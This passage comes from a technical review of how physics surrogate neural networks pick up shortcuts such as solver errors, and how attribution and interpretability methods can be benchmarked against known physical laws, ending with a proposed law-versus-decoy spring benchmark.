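A network can also learn the errors that a solver introduces into its training data. Patel's networks copied the blur or lag of their numerical scheme. Patel found the same tendency with the nonlinear Burgers equation. Measured by the strength of the shorter waves, one step of each network was 5 to 27 times closer to a step of the solver it was trained on than to a step of a more accurate solver.

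Patel then trained one of the simpler networks further on as few as 25 examples of the exact motion. The scheme's characteristic error almost disappeared from the network's response, but the network's overall error stayed at the level its architecture allowed. A tester who looked only at overall error could miss that the network had stopped copying the scheme.

### Diffusion models for flow and structural design

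Jia, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think in Physics*, suspect that physics-informed diffusion models also take shortcuts. The training loss penalises violations of the equations only in the final output. They argue that this leaves the earlier layers free to rely on patterns specific to the training set, such as artefacts of the grid.

Their remedy also applies the equations to the network's intermediate layers. During training, small decoders turn the activations of selected layers into physical fields, such as pressure, and the loss penalizes these fields for violating the equations. The decoders are needed only for training, so predictions take no extra time.

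The method improved results on several tasks. The equation error of the generated fields fell by 45% for water seeping through porous ground and by 66% for the electric potential around point charges. These gains do not show that the original models used shortcuts. Jia and colleagues suggest that the method could also help because the added loss sends a more direct training signal to the middle layers.

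The structural design task is a better test because it includes boundary conditions absent from the training data. The model receives the loads and supports and generates a structure that should be as stiff as possible for a given amount of material. Compliance measures how much the structure deforms under its load, and the table shows the percentage difference in compliance from the best design.

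| Where training applied the added physics loss | Familiar boundary conditions | Unseen boundary conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 9.24 | 7.93 |
| Early layers | 4.17 | 9.07 |
| Middle of the network | 7.21 | 5.05 |
| Late layers | 8.67 | 10.02 |
| Output | 7.47 | 7.98 |

The baseline's error was lower on unseen boundary conditions than on familiar ones, whereas we would expect it to be higher if the baseline relied on patterns tied to the familiar conditions. But the unseen cases may be easier, in which case the comparison can't show whether the baseline used a shortcut. The version with the physics loss on early layers looks more likely to have used one, because it more than halved the error on familiar cases but did worse than the baseline on unseen ones.

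Jia and colleagues report errors of 4.17% for familiar cases and 5.05% for unseen ones with their full method. The first figure is the same as the early-layer result and the second is the same as the middle-layer result, so they may not come from a single network. The middle-layer version improved on the baseline for both familiar and unseen cases, which is the best support for the remedy in this experiment.

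For turbulent flow through a channel, the remedy reduced the squared error of the reconstructed velocity by about 41%. But the study's measure of physical consistency for this task checks that the velocity fluctuations vanish at the wall and penalises sharp variations elsewhere, without using the equations of fluid flow. A field with no turbulence would get a perfect score, so the measure can't be used to tell whether the network learned how turbulence behaves.

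A more direct search for a shortcut would start with a specific clue the network might rely on. For example, a tester could train the network on data in which the load always comes from the side opposite the support, then test it on cases where the load comes from the same side. Editing the decoded field inside the network would also help show whether the later layers use it.

### Do surrogates memorise separate cases?

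A network might instead learn many local rules, each working only near some of the training examples. Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, looked for this in surrogates of a compressible gas without viscosity. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on three families of starting states, with 5,000 simulations each.

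The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the network's predictions would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The gas obeys the same equations at every moment and from every starting state. They argue that if the network had learned one general rule, an example from one time step should also affect predictions for distant time steps and for the other families.

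The measured influence of one example on another faded quickly as the time between them grew, and examples from different families had almost no influence on each other. Amarel and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly interpolate between nearby training examples. The vision transformer had the lower error on held-out simulations, but its examples influenced one another less. If influence is a good measure of how fragmented a model's learned rule is, choosing a model by test error would have favoured the one with the more fragmented rule.

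Low influence between examples may not mean that a network failed to learn a law they share. Suppose we fit a straight line to noisy points. Once the slope is right, some points pull it up and others pull it down, so giving more weight to one point does not generally improve the fit to the others, even though they all follow the same line. Influence calculated from a network's remaining errors could be low for the same reason. However, Amarel and colleagues saw the pattern throughout training, including before the networks had learned most of what the examples have in common, so this can't be the whole explanation.

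The method could also lower the measured influence, because it penalises changes to existing predictions. A network with millions of weights may adjust one prediction and leave the others almost unchanged, even if it normally computes them all in the same way. The group's later study of symmetry used a related measure and found shared learning between shifted copies of a flow, so such measures can detect it. A useful control would be to test the method on a solver with a few adjustable physical constants. Every example should influence every other through those constants, and the method should detect this.

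Tests of a surrogate's outputs can give more favourable results. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) compared several architectures, trained on small datasets, over 100-step rollouts. One convolutional network kept mass, energy and other global quantities closer to their correct values than the others did, even from starting states moderately unlike the training data. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but a network that had learned a set of local rules instead of the law could still handle moderate changes.

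### Few known cases or few tests?

The dependence on the solver's mesh is the clearest of these engineering examples, because changing the mesh exposed a large failure while the physical flow stayed the same. The diffusion experiments do not establish comparable cases in structural design or turbulence, but that is little reason to think shortcuts are rare in those fields. Patel notes that widely used benchmarks take their test data from the same solver as their training data. A network that depends on the solver's errors will pass these tests, and one that depends on the mesh will pass if the mesh also stays the same.

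Researchers also need a way to recognise the wrong rule a model has learned. The pendulum model that kept only the kinetic energy was easy to diagnose because its formula was a short sum of terms. A large surrogate has no such formula, so researchers have to guess what it might rely on and change only that. For a structural surrogate, an obvious test is to vary the loading history while keeping the final strain the same.

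## Using known physics to benchmark interpretability methods

Testing for one suspected shortcut at a time finds only shortcuts someone has already thought of. An interpretability method might find others by showing what a network relies on, but only if its results are right. We may be able to check the method by training a network on data generated from a known physical law, then seeing whether the method finds that law.

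The usual alternative to benchmarking against a known law is to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) gives the example of a method that highlights a cat's ears in a photograph. This may convince us even if the network used something else. A physical law is a less subjective standard because it specifies exactly how the output depends on each input. A simulator can also supply as many training examples as the network needs, so a low score is less likely to come from poor training. We can also calculate how the output should change when an input changes, which no formula lets us do for the label "cat". For example, doubling the speed in the Doppler law doubles the frequency shift.

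### A target with known contributions

Mamalakis and colleagues based their benchmark on a common problem in climate science, predicting a region's climate from sea surface temperatures around the world. They built it in five steps.

1. Generate a million random maps of temperature anomalies, or departures from the seasonal average, at 458 ocean grid points. The correlations between points match those in real observations.
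2. Give each grid point i its own function Cᵢ, made of straight segments with five breakpoints. An anomaly of zero always contributes zero, and neighbouring points have similar functions.
3. Add up the contributions to get the target, y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).
4. Train a network to predict y from 900,000 of the maps.
5. Apply attribution methods to its predictions for the other 100,000 maps, and correlate each set of attributions with the true contributions Cᵢ(xᵢ).

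The network explained just over 99% of the variance in y on the test maps, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

For example, a grid point's function might have a slope of 1 up to x = 1 and a slope of 3 beyond it. Its true contribution at x = 2 is then 1 + 3 = 4. The table shows what four methods would give for this point if the network had learned the target exactly, along with their average scores in the benchmark.

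| Method | What it computes | Result in the example | Average correlation with true contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output at the current input | 3 | about 0 |
| Input × Gradient | Current input times that slope | 6 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | Slope added up from zero to the current input | 4 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion-1 | Change in output when the input becomes zero | 4 | about 0.8 |

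The gradient method scores badly because it measures how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributes. If an anomaly of −1 falls on a segment with slope 2 that passes through zero, it contributes −2 to the output, but its gradient is +2.

Mamalakis and colleagues also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides each unit's value among the units that fed into it. The basic rule, LRPz, gives the same result as Input × Gradient for this type of network, so it also scored about 0.8. Another rule uses only positive signals between units. On one test map, it gave the whole Atlantic a positive contribution, although the true contribution was negative.

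The scores of about 0.8 are less informative about the methods than they look. When the target is a plain sum, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 recover every contribution exactly. They would have scored 1 if the network had matched the target perfectly, so their shortfall comes from the difference between the network and the target. Input × Gradient is wrong even in the example, yet it scored about the same. The linear regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, which Input × Gradient describes perfectly, but the average score was only about 0.55 because the regression matched the target poorly.

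### Convolutional networks and the choice of baseline

The ranking changed when the group moved to convolutional networks. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained one on 450,000 images containing circular and square frames. The network had to decide which shape covered more pixels and was right on just over 99% of the test images. Their ground truth was that every pixel in a circular frame supports the answer "circles" and every pixel in a square frame opposes it. The next table gives typical correlations with this ground truth in the images they examined.

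| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP, combined rule | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| LRP, combined rule with even sharing in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
| Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 |
| LRP, positive signals only | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The combined rule uses the basic LRP rule in the last layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, which makes its maps smoother. Mamalakis and colleagues see the smoothness as an advantage because gradients in deep networks are often noisy. But the ground truth they chose is also smooth, since it treats all pixels in a frame alike. A network could estimate the size of a square from its corners. An accurate map of that network would show only the corners, and it would score worse than a smooth map that was wrong about the network.

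The combined rule also failed a robustness test. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its predictions stayed the same. Pixels in the frames now had the value 0 and the background had −1. Input × Gradient and most LRP rules, including the combined one, always give no credit to an input of zero, so the interiors of the frames disappeared from the maps these methods produced. Deep SHAP, an approximation to SHAP for deep networks, gave similar results before and after the shift.

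Integrated Gradients failed too, because it still used zero as its baseline, the input against which it measures contributions, although the blank background was now −1. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show how much attributions depend on this choice. They trained a network to predict the world's average temperature, excluding natural fluctuations such as El Niño, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated map of 2022, it predicted 15.4°C. The methods they used produce attributions that add up to the difference between this prediction and the prediction for the baseline.

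| Baseline map | Prediction for baseline | Sum of attributions for 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C |

The baseline also affected which regions were most important. The Himalayas were among them when the baseline was 1850–1880, but not when it was 0°C. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP agreed closely whenever they used the same baseline.

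A known law therefore doesn't determine the correct attributions until we choose a baseline, and for many laws even choosing a baseline is not enough. A mass of 2 moving at speed 3 has a kinetic energy ½mv² of 9. Setting either the mass or the speed to zero removes all 9 units, so Occlusion-1 assigns 9 units to each input, for a total of 18. A sum of one-input functions avoids this problem, but gravity, kinetic energy and the Doppler law all multiply or divide their inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their additive target may not represent more complex physical problems.

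### Two networks that fit equally well

The main objection to these benchmarks is that a network can fit the data from a law without computing the law, as the copper surrogate did by relying on total strain. Suppose the law is y = x₁ + x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example. A network that computes 2x₁ fits the data perfectly, as does one that computes x₁ + x₂, but the correct explanations of the two networks differ.

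| | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The law | 3 | 3 |
| Network computing x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Network computing 2x₁ | 6 | 0 |

A method that correctly reports 6 and 0 for the network computing 2x₁ would lose marks for failing to find the law, while a method that reports 3 and 3 for both networks would get full marks despite being wrong about that one. Even a program that printed the textbook formula without examining the network would get a perfect score.

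This can also happen when the inputs are strongly correlated but not equal. If x₁ and x₂ have the same variance and a correlation of 0.98, the network that ignores x₂ still explains 99% of the variance in y. Mamalakis and colleagues relied on about that level of accuracy, and neighbouring patches of ocean often have similar temperatures.

A law can also have more than one correct description. A benchmark that tested only for Newton's force would give a lower score to the planetary network that encoded Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly.

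Probes can also recover a known law that the network has not learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* trained linear probes to read the internal energy of a gas from the activations of fluid surrogates, then searched for a formula that described the probes' output. One result was E ≈ 1.48P, where P is pressure, close to the known gas law E = 1.5P. The probe learned from energy values that already obey this law, so any accurate probe should lead to roughly the same formula. If pressure is one of the network's inputs, a layer that only passes pressure on may be enough to make the probe accurate.

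Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested how much the objection matters in the sea-temperature benchmark. They made nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations between grid points. For each version, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights at each of four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps, for a total of 360 networks.

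With 1,000 maps, stronger correlation made the agreement between attributions and true contributions vary much more, from close to poor, but did not lower the average. Krell and colleagues also measured how well the attributions matched each network's own behaviour by replacing inputs and recording the change in output. Those scores hardly changed, so the researchers conclude that the networks had learned different functions and that the attribution methods had not become less accurate.

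Using a million maps largely removed the extra variation. This makes sense if the inputs are strongly but not perfectly correlated, because a large dataset contains enough examples in which the inputs differ. If x₁ always equals x₂, more data of the same kind can't help.

Two findings by Krell and colleagues may help when the true contributions are unknown. When they treated a block of neighbouring grid points as a single input, attributions from different networks agreed much better. In the small example, x₁ and x₂ together contribute 6 in both networks. They also found that when attributions from separately trained networks agreed, they were usually closer to the truth, so disagreement could serve as a warning.

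Agreement among trained networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can all learn the same wrong law. Suppose the true law is y = 2x₁ and the inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is 4 for 2x₁ and 2 for x₁ + x₂. Linear networks trained this way would all favour x₁ + x₂, so they would agree with one another but differ from the true law.

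### Networks with a known mechanism

One reply to the objection is to build the network by hand. Zhang and colleagues first showed why this might be necessary by training a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge.

AttributionLab instead uses networks with hand-set weights. In the main example, the network finds the most common colour among coloured patches on a plain background. Some units detect exact colours. To detect a red value of 200, for example, they test whether the value is above 199 and whether it is above 200, then subtract the second result from the first. Later layers count the pixels of each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore affects the output by the same amount, and the background doesn't affect it at all. One version of the network has 17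 layers and 675,033 weights, about the size of a small trained image network.

Integrated Gradients passed this test when its baseline matched the background colour, which had the value 20 in each channel on a scale from 0 to 255. It failed when the baseline was black, a common default. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check a popular way of scoring attributions when the correct answer is unknown, which is to add or remove pixels in order of their supposed importance and watch the output. The scores can be misleading if the altered image is unlike the training data, because that alone may change the output. To imitate this problem, they added units that disturb the network's pixel count whenever an unfamiliar colour appears. They then ranked the attribution methods by each score and compared the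 rankings with the one based on the known mechanism.

| Score | Rank correlation, network disturbed by unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation, undisturbed network |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pixels | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Removing pixels | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Changing random groups of pixels | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This is a reason for some caution about Krell and colleagues' conclusion, since they compute one of their scores by replacing 50 randomly chosen grid points with zero. A more direct check would be to give their networks maps in which normally similar grid points differ. Networks that had learned different functions should then make different predictions.

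Researchers can also choose a network's mechanism in advance without setting every weight by hand. One approach compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. Another trains an ordinary network so that swapping a chosen part of its activations has a prescribed effect on the output. The second network is closer to one in normal use, but the tester still has to confirm that no other part of it performs the same function.

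### Measuring the truth by intervention

Researchers can also keep an ordinary trained network and measure what its output depends on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of part of an input as the change in the network's output when that part is removed or reduced. In one task the network identifies bird silhouettes, and the researchers remove a wing, the beak or another part. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble those the network was trained on. The network doesn't have to be very accurate, because interpretability methods are judged against its own behaviour. In a second task, based on the outlines of the same birds, the classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63.

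None of the nine methods tested did well on every kind of data. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best score was 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for outlines. The highest score, 0.98, came from Gradient on a table of three numerical inputs, although Gradient had scored close to zero in the sea-temperature benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.64.

The ranking reverses because the two benchmarks define importance differently. In the numerical task, each input takes values in steps of 0.01, and its importance is the change in output when it drops by one step. For such a small step, that change is nearly 0.01 times the slope, which Gradient measures. In the sea-temperature benchmark, an input's importance is how much it contributes compared with a value of zero. A ranking of methods is therefore meaningful only together with the intervention that defines the right answer.

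Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that the output depends on. If a network outputs the larger of two inputs and both equal 3, setting either one to zero leaves the output at 3. Each input would get an importance of zero, even though setting both to zero lowers the output to 0.

We can also use a physical law to test the network before we test the method. In *LAWFUL*, Chen and colleagues score a network by whether its output changes as the Doppler law requires when the speed changes, not by whether an explanation resembles the formula. In the small example, setting x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5 gives 8 from the network that computes the law and 6 from the one that computes 2x₁. We then know which explanation a method should find for each network.

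Sometimes a physical law makes x₁ and x₂ equal. No real state can then separate the two networks, so we have to intervene on the inputs or activations artificially. A benchmark for methods that examine activations also needs networks with a known internal mechanism, because output tests can't reveal that mechanism.

### A minimal benchmark

The evidence above suggests a small benchmark with three kinds of network. The proposed benchmark would measure how often a method finds the law in networks that use it and in networks that don't.

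Take a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 1. The network receives the position x and velocity v and predicts the largest stretch, which is √(x² + v²), or √(2E) in terms of the energy E. Suppose every training example shows the mass at the same point in its swing, moving outwards, so that v is always 4x/3. The largest stretch is then always 5|x|/3, and a network can predict it perfectly without using the velocity.

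| Network | Rule for the output | Output for x = 3, v = 4 | Output for x = 3, v = 0 | Does it use energy as the law requires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | √(2E) | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Decoy | 5\|x\|/3 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Random weights | None planted | Arbitrary | Arbitrary | No |

The law network and the decoy should both compute energy and position in their hidden units. They should differ only in that the law network's output is connected to energy and the decoy's to position. A method that treated a high probe score as proof that the network uses energy would be right about every law network and wrong about every decoy.

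Activation patching should distinguish the law network from the decoy and the random network. Replacing the encoded energy of x = 3, v = 4 with that of x = 6, v = 8 should change the law network's output from 5 to 10 and leave the decoy's at 5. The random network's output may change too, so researchers have to compare the size of the change with the change expected from the law, not just detect a change.

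If a test network stored energy in a single unit, it would be too easy to find. We can spread the energy over many units by multiplying the layer's activations by a random invertible matrix and applying the inverse in the next layer. Different matrices give as many test networks as we want. Some versions should also store several copies of the energy.

For each method, we would report the share of law networks in which it finds the law, and the false-alarm rate separately for decoys and random networks. Suppose a method reports the law in 90 of 100 law networks and in 85 of 100 decoys. Despite the high detection rate, a positive result is almost no evidence that a network uses the law. A method that reports it in 80 law networks and 4 decoys is much more useful, because a positive result is 20 times as common in law networks as in decoys. Even with zero false alarms among 100 decoys, the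 true false-alarm rate could be up to about 3%.

The researcher applying the method should not know which network is which, and should have access only to states with v = 4x/3. Otherwise, they could test the output at v = 0. That would be the better test in this example, but with a real surrogate we usually don't know which decoy to look for.

A harder version would use trained networks. Networks trained on states from the whole swing should tend to learn the law, while those trained at one fixed point could learn either the law or the decoy. The tester can run the trained networks on other states to see which they compute. Some will probably fall between the two, so the method should report how strongly the output depends on energy, not just whether it does.

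### From small systems to large models

Success on a small network is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one. Even between fairly small networks, results differed widely. Integrated Gradients had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions in the fully connected sea-temperature network, but 0.5 to 0.6 in the convolutional one, although the tasks differed too. Mamalakis and colleagues then applied the same methods to a network almost twice as deep, which counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) in simulated weather. The weaknesses seen in the simpler task carried over, and several gradient-based maps were too noisy to interpret. They could not measure the accuracy of the better-looking maps because no one knows the correct attributions for the weather network.

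A failure on a small system is easier to learn from than a pass. If a method gives the wrong sign in a network whose mechanism we know, it isn't reliable for all networks, and a user needs a reason to expect better from it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues use their tests this way. They say that passing does not prove a method faithful in general, and that their hand-built networks do not fully resemble trained ones. These networks also handle only image and other simple tasks, and none is a transformer. Zhang and colleagues found similar sign and baseline problems in maps from a standard image network, but they had no known answer to compare those maps with.

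There is even less evidence that methods for examining a network's internals work at larger scales. Patkhedkar and colleagues tested their tool for matching layers to physical quantities on only two small systems and left larger ones to future work. In Walrus, thousands of features passed a test for enstrophy, but no one knows which of them, if any, the model uses to predict the flow.

Larger networks may use different rules in different conditions, which a spring network with a few hidden units doesn't test for. Researchers can build benchmark networks of increasing size and plant a law and a decoy in each. When a network is too large to build by hand, they could do this by training a surrogate so that swapping certain activations has a prescribed effect. If a method's false-alarm rate rises with network size, that would be a reason to distrust it on Walrus, even before anyone knows how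 Walrus makes its predictions.
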